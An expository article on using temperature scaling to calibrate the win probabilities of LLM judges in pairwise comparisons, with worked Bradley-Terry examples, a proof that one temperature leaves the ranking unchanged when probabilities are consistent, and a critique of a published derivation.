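# Temperature scaling of pairwise judge probabilities: why it corrects confidence and when it leaves the ranking unchanged

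## From pairwise judgments to a ranking

Developers use large language models as judges to assess text in place of human readers. In pairwise judging, the model sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers repeat this over many pairs and combine the results into a ranking, either of the answers or of the systems that wrote them. The judge can also attach a probability to each choice, but these probabilities are often too extreme. For example, a judge that assigns 90% to its choices may be right much less often than that. Temperature scaling, a common correction, uses a single number to move every probability towards or away from one half. Whether this changes the ranking depends on how consistent the probabilities are with one another and on how developers compute the ranking from them.

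Asking a model to compare texts can match human judgments better than asking it to grade them, at least with small models, but it takes more calls. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, tried both on SummEval, a benchmark of 100 articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, which people had already graded on four qualities such as coherence. When the prompt asked for a score from 1 to 10, none of their open models reached a rank correlation of 0.20 with the human grades (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). When the same models compared pairs, most of those with 3 billion parameters or more scored between 0.30 and 0.50. Comparing every pair of N items in both orders takes N(N − 1) calls, so 16 summaries need 240 and 1,056 stories need over 1.1 million.

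### Reading a probability from the judge

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a number for every entry in its vocabulary, the logit, and a higher logit means a likelier token. Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, read the judge's probability straight from these numbers. Their prompt shows an article and two summaries with the labels A and B, then asks "Which Summary is more coherent, Summary A or Summary B?" They begin the reply themselves with the word "Summary", so that almost all the probability for the next token falls on "A" or "B". From the two logits, z_A and z_B, they compute

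p = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B))

The formula ignores every other token and rescales the probabilities of these two so that they sum to one. The result is a win probability, p_ij, which is the probability the judge assigns to item i being better than item j.

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(z_A) gives p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_A − z_B))), so p depends only on the gap between the logits. This is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), evaluated at x = z_A − z_B. It turns any real number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. Its inverse is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so the judge's log-odds are exactly z_A − z_B. Logits of 12 and 11, or of 3 and 2, give log-odds of 1, odds of about 2.72 to 1, and a win probability of 0.731.

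Log-odds are zero at p = 0.5, positive when the judge favours i and negative when it favours j. A probability of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, and a probability of 0.1 has log-odds of −2.20. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and when p is near 0 or 1, a small change in probability produces a large change in log-odds. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40 to the log-odds, more than the 2.20 added by going from 0.5 to 0.9.

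All of this requires token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has them, but commercial services increasingly withhold them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters from a request unless reasoning effort is set to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性* lists the log-probability field among those that its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores. The evidence for Google's models is weaker. In a forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user reports that those two models returned no log probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

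Liusie and colleagues suggest a substitute, which is to sample the judge's written verdict K times and take the share of samples that pick i. This estimate is coarse. With ten samples, a judge whose true probability is 0.99 will pick the same answer all ten times about 90% of the time, which gives an estimate of 1 and infinite log-odds. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) instead have the judge grade each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria. They average the six differences between the answers' grades, multiply the average by a constant fitted to data, and apply the logistic function. Both methods produce a p_ij, so the rest of the argument applies to them too.

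### Averaging over both orders

Judges often show position bias, which means they favour the answer in a particular position regardless of its content. Let p_ij be the probability the judge gives i when i comes first, and p_ji the probability it gives j when j comes first. For an unbiased judge, p_ij + p_ji = 1. If a judge gives A 0.80 when A comes first and B 0.338 when B comes first, the sum is 1.138, so the judge favours whichever answer comes first.

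The usual remedy is to run both orders and average the two estimates for the same item:

p'_ij = (p_ij + 1 − p_ji) / 2

In this example, the average is (0.80 + 0.662) / 2 = 0.731. By construction, p'_ij and p'_ji sum to one. A judge that always assigns 0.9 to whichever answer comes first gets an average of 0.5, which is appropriate because its choices carry no information about the answers.

Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* that averaging doubles the number of calls per pair, and that those calls might be more useful on new pairs. They instead treat the bias as a constant shift in the score difference, like home advantage in a football model. Fathullah and Gales estimate this shift together with the scores. Averaging is simpler and makes no assumption about the form of the bias. After averaging, p_ij can stand for the averaged value,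 and p_ji is 1 − p_ij.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Turning pairwise results into one list is an old problem in statistics. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount, Ernst Zermelo published the standard answer in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it again independently in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a score s_i and sets

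p_ij = σ(s_i − s_j)

Equivalently, the log-odds of i over j are s_i − s_j. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The Elo ratings used in chess and on chatbot leaderboards are the same scores in different units. In the version that Kargi and Salinas use, a gap of 1 in s is about 174 Elo points.

Take three items, A, B and C, with scores 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

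| Pair | Score difference | Odds | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 2.72 | p_AB = 0.731 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 1.65 | p_BC = 0.622 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 4.48 | p_AC = 0.818 |

Converting the probabilities to log-odds gives ln(0.731 / 0.269) = 1.00 for A over B, ln(0.622 / 0.378) = 0.50 for B over C, and ln(0.818 / 0.182) = 1.50 for A over C. The first two log-odds add up to the third, but the probabilities don't add in this way.

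A judge's probabilities are consistent if their log-odds add up for all items, so that log-odds(i,k) = log-odds(i,j) + log-odds(j,k). Hamilton and colleagues trace this condition to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1955 in terms of odds, which multiply where log-odds add. The condition is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model, in which log-odds(i,j) = s_i − s_j. Bradley-Terry probabilities are consistent because (s_i − s_j) + (s_j − s_k) = s_i − s_k. Conversely, if the probabilities are consistent, we can pick any item r as a reference and define s_i as the log-odds of i over r. Then log-odds(i,k) = log-odds(i,r) + log-odds(r,k) = s_i − s_k, so these scores reproduce every probability exactly.

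This condition is demanding because sixteen summaries make 120 unordered pairs, and fifteen free score differences must account for all 120 log-odds. If the judge in the example had given A over C a probability of 0.70, with log-odds of 0.85, each pair would have the same winner as before, but no three scores would fit all three log-odds. Real judges violate the condition to varying degrees, which causes many of the problems that can arise with temperature scaling.

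### Fitting the scores

In practice the scores are unknown, and a fit has to find the ones that best match the comparisons. The classical method uses only who won. Let y_ij be 1 if i won and 0 if j won. The hard fit chooses the scores that maximise the log-likelihood

Σ [ y_ij ln σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − y_ij) ln(1 − σ(s_i − s_j)) ]

where the sum runs over all comparisons. With a language model judge, y_ij is 1 when p_ij is above 0.5. Liusie and colleagues proposed in 2024 to keep the rest of the information and put the probability itself in place of the win:

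Σ [ p_ij ln σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − p_ij) ln(1 − σ(s_i − s_j)) ]

This is the soft fit, which in effect counts the comparison as 0.731 of a win for A and 0.269 of a win for B. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) give both formulas in *Who can we trust?* and note that the soft one reduces to the hard one when every probability is 0 or 1.

At the maximum of the soft fit, the slope with respect to each score is zero. For every item i this means

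Σ_j ( p_ij − σ(s_i − s_j) ) = 0

The expected wins for i under the model must equal the fractional wins the judge gave it. When the probabilities are consistent, the true scores make each bracket zero, so the soft fit on the example returns 1.5, 0.5 and 0, up to a common shift.

The hard fit uses only the fact that A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. Since A never loses, raising its score always raises the likelihood, so there is no maximum at finite scores. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that prevents this: however the items are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. A leaderboard that compares systems on thousands of requests will normally meet this condition, because weak systems sometimes win. Many fits also subtract a small penalty for large scores. With the penalty that Kargi and Salinas use, 0.01 times the sum of the squared scores, the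 hard fit gives A, B and C scores of about 2.86, 0 and −2.86. The order is right, but the gap between A and B is now the same as the gap between B and C, although the judge's log-odds made it twice as wide, and the fitted chance that A beats B has risen from 0.731 to 0.946.

### Three separate questions

To say how good a ranking is, researchers usually compare it with a human ranking of the same items. The standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For n items without ties it is

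ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's places in the two lists. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. If the judge ranks the items A, B, C and people rank them A, C, B, two items are each one place off, and ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Many papers print the figure times 100, so when Qian and colleagues report 45.33 for one judge on SummEval, the correlation is about 0.45, an average over the articles. The measure uses places and nothing else. Scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 0 earn the same ρ as scores of 2.86, 0 and −2.86.

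A judge can therefore do well or badly on three separate questions: who wins one comparison, how sure the judge is, and how all the items are ordered. Kargi and Salinas measured something close to each for eight judges, using hard fits over 55 chatbots that people had also compared. All eight agreed poorly with people on single comparisons, with Cohen's kappa between 0.15 and 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Their orderings were still good, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.98, presumably because errors partly cancel over hundreds of comparisons.

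The distances between scores, which determine how confident the fitted model is, followed neither. Gemma4-26B-A4B produced the best ordering of the eight (0.976), but its scores differed from the human ratings by 55.9 Elo points on average. Qwen3-32B ordered the chatbots very slightly worse (0.968), but its scores differed by 27.5 points. In the running example, a judge might give A a 0.90 probability of beating B when A really wins 73% of such comparisons. The judge would be overconfident, but it would still name A as the winner and could still produce the order A, B, C, so neither the winner nor the order would reveal the error.

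## What calibration means for a judge, and how a temperature improves it

Overconfidence of this kind shows up when we compare the judge's probabilities with what people chose. A judge is calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 win 70% of the time, those it gives 0.9 win 90% of the time, and so on. With y = 1 when people prefer i and y = 0 when they prefer j, the condition is

P(y = 1 | p_ij = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

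*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration this way for classifiers in general. The definition applies to groups of comparisons. A single comparison can't show that a probability of 0.8 was wrong, because an answer with that chance of winning should lose one time in five.

Most studies of judges use the confidence, max(p, 1 − p), the probability the judge gives to its own pick. Confidence runs from 0.5 to 1, and a calibrated judge is right as often as its confidence implies.

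### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To check calibration, researchers sort the comparisons into bins of similar confidence and compute the judge's accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against mean confidence. The points of a calibrated judge lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident judge lie below it. Suppose a judge makes 200 comparisons:

| Comparisons | Mean confidence | Judge right | Accuracy | Gap |
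|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.60 | 22 | 0.550 | 0.050 |
| 60 | 0.80 | 40 | 0.667 | 0.133 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 81 | 0.810 | 0.140 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the comparisons:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The weighted average gap between the judge's confidence and its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.050 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.5 × 0.140 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

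ECE has two weaknesses. Its value depends on the number of bins, as *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (Giovannotti and Gammerman, 2024) points out. It also doesn't measure whether a judge can tell easy comparisons from hard ones. A judge that reports 0.85 every time and is right 85% of the time has an ECE of zero, but we can't use its confidence to decide which verdicts to trust.

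Something close to this happens in practice. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to state its confidence when judging pairs from RewardBench, a set of human-labelled preferences. The ECE was only 0.059, the lowest of the four methods they tried with that judge on those pairs. But when one correct and one incorrect verdict were drawn at random, the correct one had the higher confidence only about 48.5% of the time, no better than chance.

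### Human preferences as the reference

A judge's answer usually counts as right if it agrees with a person's. But people disagree, and the chatbot comparisons that Kargi and Salinas use have only one human vote each. If 70% of people would prefer answer A, a judge that gives A a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, even though 30% of the votes will go to the other answer. Accuracy in a bin therefore reflects both the judge's mistakes and disagreement among voters.

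People also declare ties, which a probability that A beats B does not account for. Badshah and colleagues drop them. Kargi and Salinas also drop them when fitting the temperature, although about 40% of the human votes in their data are ties. As a check, they also counted each tie as half a win for each side. The fitted β (1/T) fell to about 56% of its former value, so the temperature rose by a factor of about 1.8.

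When ties are excluded, a calibrated 0.8 means an 80% chance that people prefer this answer, given that they prefer one of the two. If 40% of votes are ties at every level of confidence, the chance of an outright vote for this answer is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Both probabilities are valid but measure different things, so a study's temperature is hard to interpret if the study doesn't report how it treated ties.

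### How large the errors are

Probabilities read directly from a judge's tokens are often badly overconfident. Badshah and colleagues tested four open models on 2,000 untied comparisons from each of three preference datasets. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities ranged from 0.092, for Llama-3.1-70B on RewardBench, to 0.239, for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 73% of the MT-Bench comparisons, so if it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 97%.

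*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports calibration by bin for 490 pairs. In the bin where the token probability of A averaged 0.98, A won 61% of the time. In the bin where it averaged 0.03, A still won 31% of the time. When the judge instead wrote out a probability, the top bin averaged 0.88 and A won 76% of the time. The gap between probability and win rate averaged 0.27 across bins for token probabilities and 0.12 for written ones. This average gives a nearly empty bin the same weight as a full one, so it isn't comparable with an ECE.

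### Dividing the log-odds

Temperature scaling replaces every probability p with

p̃ = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

where T is a positive number, the same for every comparison. The corresponding formula for 1 − p̃ has the same denominator and (1 − p)^(1/T) on top. Dividing one by the other gives the new odds:

p̃ / (1 − p̃) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/T)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln(p̃ / (1 − p̃)) = (1/T) · ln(p / (1 − p))

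The formula divides the log-odds by T. A probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. With T = 2, the odds become √9 = 3 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.75. With T = 0.5, the odds become 81 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.988. The judge from the end of the previous section, with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 73%, needs T = 2.20 / 1.00 = 2.2.

A probability of exactly 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 for any T. No other probability crosses 0.5, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number can't change their sign. The judge therefore keeps every pick, and its accuracy stays the same. As T grows, all other probabilities approach 0.5, and as T approaches zero, they approach 0 or 1. The formula needs only the probabilities, not the logits.

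### Fitting the temperature

To choose T, developers need comparisons with known human preferences, preferably ones they won't use to report results. The usual criterion is the log-loss, the average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened). For comparison k, let ℓ_k be the log-odds of the judge's pick, and let y_k be 1 if people agreed with the pick and 0 if they didn't. With β = 1/T, the log-loss is

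L(β) = −(1/n) Σ_k [ y_k ln σ(βℓ_k) + (1 − y_k) ln(1 − σ(βℓ_k)) ]

Its slope is

L′(β) = (1/n) Σ_k ℓ_k ( σ(βℓ_k) − y_k )

and its second derivative is (1/n) Σ_k ℓ_k² σ(βℓ_k)(1 − σ(βℓ_k)). No term of the second derivative can be negative, so L is convex in β. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove this for any number of answer options. A convex function has no false minima, so almost any search method will find the best β.

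At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives a matching condition:

Σ_k ℓ_k σ(ℓ_k / T) = Σ_k ℓ_k y_k

The left side is what the adjusted probabilities predict, and the right side is what happened. Each comparison has a weight of ℓ_k, so confident verdicts count most. Mattei and Loureiro give an equivalent condition, that the observed log-loss must equal the log-loss expected under the adjusted probabilities.

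For the 200 comparisons in the table, we'd expect a log-loss of 0.384 if the judge's original probabilities were correct, but the actual log-loss is 0.650. The fit gives T = 2.03, where the expected and actual log-loss are both 0.572. The confidences of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 become 0.550, 0.665 and 0.811, very close to the accuracies of 0.550, 0.667 and 0.810, and the ECE falls from 0.12 to about 0.001. I chose the numbers so that one temperature would suit all three bins, and it fits real judges less well.

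If the judge makes no errors on the calibration set, the fit breaks down. Every y_k is then 1, so more confidence always lowers the loss and T goes to zero. This can easily happen by chance with a small set, since a judge that is right 90% of the time gets ten out of ten comparisons right about 35% of the time. The fit would then push that judge's probabilities to 0 or 1, even though it still makes errors. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a little smoothing to the fit. If instead the judge's picks are right only half the time, however confident it is, the fit pushes T towards infinity and every probability towards 0.5.

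Some researchers instead pick the T with the lowest ECE. This directly optimizes the reported number, but ECE jumps whenever a comparison moves from one bin to another, so it can have several minima whose locations depend on the bins. With a single bin, any T that makes average confidence equal to average accuracy gets a perfect score, even if the judge is overconfident on some comparisons and underconfident on others. Log-loss is the better default for fitting because it needs no bins and the true probabilities give the lowest loss on average. ECE can then serve as a check on separate data.

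### Where the method comes from

Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who tested in 1958 whether a set of yes-or-no forecasts was calibrated by fitting β and checking whether it differed from 1. When β is above 1, in Cox's words, the "probabilities show the right general pattern of variation, but do not vary enough". When it is below 1, they vary too much, which is the usual problem with judges. Cox's paper, "Two further applications of a model for binary regression", is a four-page note in *Biometrika*, listed in Nuffield College's *Publications of Sir David Cox*.

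In 1999 John Platt proposed a related correction with two parameters, σ(az + b), where z is the classifier's raw output. Temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. Guo and colleagues popularized it in 2017 and knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. They found that the image classifiers of the time were much more confident than accurate, and that a single temperature corrected most of this miscalibration. It reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 16.53% to 1.26%. More flexible methods mostly did no better, and some overfitted the calibration data.

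### What a temperature does for judges

Fathullah and Gales applied the formula to Flan-T5 3B, judging the SummEval summaries on four qualities. Without averaging over the two orders, they found:

| Quality | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 9.80% | 1.02% |
| Consistency | 3.77% | 0.68% |
| Fluency | 9.87% | 1.28% |
| Relevance | 11.86% | 0.98% |

These are best-case figures because Fathullah and Gales fitted a separate temperature for each quality, minimising ECE on the same data they used for evaluation. Overfitting is probably slight, since each fit sets only one number from up to 24,000 comparisons. The bigger uncertainty is whether a temperature fitted for coherence would work for fluency, or for another collection of texts.

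Kargi and Salinas fitted β to differences between rubric scores by minimizing log-loss. For Qwen3-32B, ECE fell from 0.14 at β = 1 to 0.03 at the fitted value of 0.50. The 0.14 is less meaningful than it looks, because a score difference isn't a probability and β = 1 is an arbitrary way to turn it into one. Here β partly converts units, so when three of the judges graded from 0 to 100 instead of from 1 to 10, the fitted β fell to between 0.037 and 0.051, roughly a tenth of its former size.

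After fitting, seven of the eight judges had an ECE between 0.027 and 0.058. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at 0.10, with accuracy about ten points below confidence in every bin. On French-language comparisons, with a new β for each judge, five of seven judges had an ECE between 0.029 and 0.063, but Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B had 0.101 and 0.080. For those two, the size of the score difference barely predicted whether people would agree with the judge.

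There is no standard temperature to copy, and work on other kinds of judgment suggests how much the value varies. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports nearly perfect calibration at T = 1.75 for a small model trained to check answers against a reference. *Safety-Flag* (2026) finds best temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0 for general-purpose language models used as content moderators.

A fitted temperature also does not always work on new data. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) calls this a significant drawback of the method. In *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), a study of models that return probabilities for decisions, fitted temperatures below 1 lowered the benchmark score of Qwen3.5-4B from 66.6 to 64.6. The study therefore raised all such temperatures to 1. Scaling improved the scores of two overconfident Gemma 4 models, whose temperatures were above 1, by 6.7 and 10.0 points.

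A very high temperature is a warning sign, because flattening the probabilities can lower ECE without making them more useful. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), several fits on social-science tasks reached the highest temperature the search allowed, which flattened the probabilities of models whose confidence carried little information.

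### Recalibration and sampling temperature

Most users know temperature as a setting that controls how random a model's text is. The model divides all its logits by this sampling temperature, τ, before it draws the next token. If the answer is a single token and only "A" and "B" are possible, the chance of drawing "A" is

exp(z_A/τ) / (exp(z_A/τ) + exp(z_B/τ)) = σ((z_A − z_B)/τ)

This is the recalibration formula with τ in place of T. A judge sampled at τ = 2 would answer "A" with a probability equal to its recalibrated probability at T = 2. However, we use sampling temperature to change how the model draws its answer, and recalibration to change the probability we attach to an answer.

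The match also requires leaving out every other token. Giovannotti and Gammerman varied the temperature for Llama 2 7B on yes-or-no questions. When they kept the whole vocabulary in the denominator, ECE was lowest near τ = 1.8 and rose quickly on either side. This is presumably in part because a higher temperature also moves probability to words other than "yes" and "no".

When the judge reasons in text before giving a verdict, sampling temperature and recalibration temperature can have different effects. Sampling temperature affects every word of the reasoning, and the probability of a verdict is an average over all the arguments the judge might write. Suppose that at τ = 1 a judge writes one argument 40% of the time and then always picks A. The other 60% of the time it writes a second argument and picks A with probability 0.4. Overall it picks A with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.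 If the model chooses the whole argument in a single step, then at τ = 0 it always writes the second one and picks B. Recalibration can move 0.64 closer to or further from one half, but it cannot make B the more likely verdict.

The two settings can also have quite different values in the same study. Kargi and Salinas ran their judges at a sampling temperature of 0 and then fitted β separately.

Reading the logits of the verdict token doesn't recover the 0.64, because by then the judge has written one particular argument and the logits reflect only what follows from it. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) similarly consider calibration methods based on a single token's logits inapplicable to reasoning judges, because these judges produce many tokens. They tested three alternatives on human preferences, using six judges built on Llama and Qwen models. Confidence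 that the judge wrote down had an ECE between 0.120 and 0.195. When confidence was instead the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed with the majority, the ECE varied more across judges, from 0.065 to 0.310. The ECE was between 0.039 and 0.093 with a probe, a small linear model trained to predict from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict was correct.

A developer can still fit a temperature to written confidences or vote shares, since the formula needs only a probability. But no temperature can change a unanimous vote, because its log-odds are infinite. Adding one imaginary vote to each side makes the log-odds finite, so that a temperature can change them. Ten votes out of ten, for example, become 11/12, or 0.917.

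## Why the scores shrink and the order stays

Temperature scaling divides the judge's log-odds by a positive number T, and in the Bradley-Terry model log-odds are differences between scores. If one set of scores fits the judge's probabilities exactly, the same scores divided by T fit the corrected probabilities exactly, and the division doesn't change which of two scores is larger. Fathullah and Gales published this result in an appendix on calibration, concluding that a temperature "has no impact at all on the predicted rankings". That is right when the probabilities are consistent, but their derivation skips a step, and the result needs conditions that often fail in practice.

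### The proof

Suppose the judge's probabilities are consistent, so that some scores satisfy p_ij = σ(s_i − s_j) for every comparison. The log-odds of i over j are then s_i − s_j, and the temperature divides them by T:

ln(p̃_ij / (1 − p̃_ij)) = (s_i − s_j)/T = s_i/T − s_j/T

Applying the logistic function to both sides gives

p̃_ij = σ(s_i/T − s_j/T)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with s_i/T in place of s_i. The scores s/T therefore reproduce every corrected probability, so these probabilities are consistent too.

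We still have to show that the soft fit finds these scores. Let q be the probability that the fitted model gives to i over j. The comparison adds

p̃_ij ln q + (1 − p̃_ij) ln(1 − q)

to the log-likelihood. The slope of this expression in q is p̃_ij/q − (1 − p̃_ij)/(1 − q), which is positive while q is below p̃_ij, zero when the two are equal, and negative above. So each comparison contributes most when q = p̃_ij. Usually no set of scores can achieve this for all comparisons at once. Here s/T does, so no other scores can have a higher likelihood.

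*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) uses the same fact for ordinary win counts. If every win count equals its expected value under the model, the fit returns the true strengths exactly. This holds even when some pairs meet more often than others, because the true strengths maximize each pair's term in the sum, however many times that term is counted.

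Could other scores, u, do equally well? Only if they also reproduce every probability. Then u_i − u_j = s_i/T − s_j/T for each pair that the judge compared, or

u_i − s_i/T = u_j − s_j/T

The scores u and s/T therefore differ by the same amount for i as for j. If the judge also compared j with k, the difference is the same for k, and so on along any chain of comparisons. If such chains link all the items, u is s/T plus a constant. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, fix the constant by making the scores sum to zero.

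A chain of 15 comparisons would be enough to connect 16 summaries. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that if the comparisons fall into separate groups, however, more data from within those groups cannot settle the order between items in different groups. Temperature scaling then has no complete order to keep or change.

The hard fit requires that, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. The soft fit meets this condition automatically, because a probability strictly between 0 and 1 gives each side part of a win, and no positive temperature moves such a probability to 0 or 1.

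With T = 2, the running example becomes:

| Pair | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.622 | 0.562 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

The new log-odds still add up (0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75), and the soft fit returns scores of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 instead of 1.5, 0.5 and 0. On the Elo scale, A's lead over B falls from about 174 points to 87. A's lead over B is still twice B's lead over C.

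The new scores s̃ are the old scores divided by the temperature, s̃ = s/T, because Fathullah and Gales derive p = σ(T(s̃_i − s̃_j)). They describe the new scores as "linearly scaled by the temperature T", which sounds like multiplication. The slip doesn't affect the ranking, but it would matter to anyone who uses the scores to predict wins. Multiplying by 2 would give scores of 3, 1 and 0 and raise the predicted chance that A beats B to 0.881, instead of lowering it to 0.622 as intended.

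The proof also shows why a developer needs human preferences to fit T. The judge's own comparisons can't determine it, because scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 0 with no correction predict exactly the same probabilities as scores of 3, 1 and 0 with a temperature of 2. Qian and colleagues make this point about their own model, which gives each judge a scale parameter. They note that with a single judge, the item scores can absorb the parameter, making it uninformative.

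### Only a temperature keeps every consistent set consistent

A developer could recalibrate a judge in many other ways, for instance by moving each probability a fixed fraction of the way towards one half. None of them has the property that the proof uses. To see why, suppose a recalibration turns log-odds of x into log-odds of g(x), with the same increasing function g for every pair. Take three items with scores x + y, y and 0. The log-odds are x for the first item over the second, y for the second over the third, and x + y for the first over the third. After recalibration, they are consistent only if

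g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y)

We can choose any x and y, so this must hold for all real numbers. Mathematicians know it as Cauchy's functional equation, and an increasing function can satisfy it in only one way:

- Setting x = y = 0 gives g(0) = 2g(0), so g(0) = 0. Setting y = −x then gives g(−x) = −g(x).
- Let β = g(1). Adding n ones gives g(n) = nβ. Since n copies of m/n add up to m, g(m/n) = (m/n)β, so g multiplies every fraction by β.
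- Any other number x lies between two fractions that can be as close together as we like. Because g is increasing, g(x) lies between β times the lower fraction and β times the upper one, which leaves only g(x) = βx.

Since g(1) must exceed g(0), β is positive. The recalibration therefore multiplies all log-odds by a positive constant, which is temperature scaling with T = 1/β.

Other corrections can produce probabilities that no set of scores fits. For example, moving each probability p a fifth of the way towards one half gives 0.8p + 0.1, which changes the running example's 0.731, 0.622 and 0.818 to 0.685, 0.598 and 0.754. The log-odds for A over B and B over C are then 0.78 and 0.40, which add up to 1.17 before rounding, but the log-odds for A over C are 1.12, so no three scores fit all of them. Platt's correction, σ(az + b), has a similar problem unless b is zero, because b is added once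 to the log-odds for A over C but twice to the sum of the log-odds for A over B and B over C.

The ranking can stay the same even when the probabilities lose consistency. After they move towards one half, A still beats B and C, and B still beats C, but the developer can no longer rely on the proof.

Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2013) reached the same conclusion for decision analysis in *Axiomatic properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*. In that setting, an expert states how many times better one option is than another, and consistent ratios multiply along a chain, as odds do. Brunelli and Fedrizzi argue that the only continuous transformation that preserves this consistency raises every ratio to a power b. Temperature scaling does this to odds, with b = 1/T. Powers above 1 strengthen the preferences, powers between 0 and 1 weaken them, and negative powers reverse them.

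A weaker requirement, reciprocity, is not enough to force the power form, though they also argue that it is. Reciprocity means that if i is three times as good as j, then j is a third as good as i. Cubing all log-odds preserves reciprocity, since (−x)³ = −x³, and is continuous and increasing. But it turns log-odds of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5, where the first two sum to the third, into 1.0, 0.125 and 3.375, where they don't.

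Mattei and Loureiro prove that, for any number of answer options, temperature scaling is the only linear transformation of a classifier's logits that never changes its top choice. Cubing the log-odds never changes the winner of a comparison either, but it isn't linear, so their theorem doesn't rule it out.

### What the proof assumes

The result depends on four conditions:

- The same positive temperature applies to every comparison.
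- The judge's probabilities are consistent.
- Only the comparisons determine the scores, with no penalty on large scores.
- The set of comparisons is the same at every temperature.

A single temperature is the usual choice for one judge, but not when a developer calibrates several judges separately and pools their verdicts.

The temperature must also be strictly positive. As T approaches zero, the soft fit turns into the hard fit. Qian and colleagues describe the hard fit as this limit and add that both fits give the same ranking when the probabilities are consistent. This is true if the judge compares every pair, but it can fail if some pairs are missing. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 against B and 0.6 against C, and never compares B with C. The soft fit puts B 2.20/T below A and C only 0.41/T below A, so C ranks above B at every positive temperature. The hard fit uses only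 the fact that A beat both, so it cannot separate B from C.

The condition on the set of comparisons is unnecessary if the other three hold exactly, because any set that connects the items then gives s/T. It matters if one of the others fails, because some methods choose the next pair to compare based on the scores so far, and a temperature can change which pairs they choose.

### The gap in the published derivation

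Fathullah and Gales begin with the condition for the best soft fit, which says that a sum of differences between the judge's probabilities and the model's must be zero. They then look at "a single element of the sum" and set p̃_ij = σ(s̃_i − s̃_j) for that pair. From there the algebra is correct, but the fit doesn't require each element to be zero. It requires only that the differences for each item add up to zero, and a sum can be zero even if none of its terms is. To see this, take the inconsistent version of the running example, in which the judge gives A over C 0.70 instead of 0.818. Before any temperature correction, the soft fit gives scores of 1.080, 0.306 and 0, and the model's probabilities compare with the judge's as follows:

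| Pair | Judge | Fitted model | Judge minus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.731 | 0.684 | +0.047 |
| B over C | 0.622 | 0.576 | +0.047 |
| A over C | 0.700 | 0.747 | −0.047 |

The model underestimates A's chance of beating B and overestimates its chance of beating C, and the two errors cancel. The errors also cancel for B and for C, even though the model doesn't match the judge on any pair.

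The conclusion about the scores then fails too. With T = 2, the soft fit gives 0.534, 0.144 and 0, while halving the original scores would give 0.540, 0.153 and 0. The order is still A, B, C, but this no longer follows from the proof.

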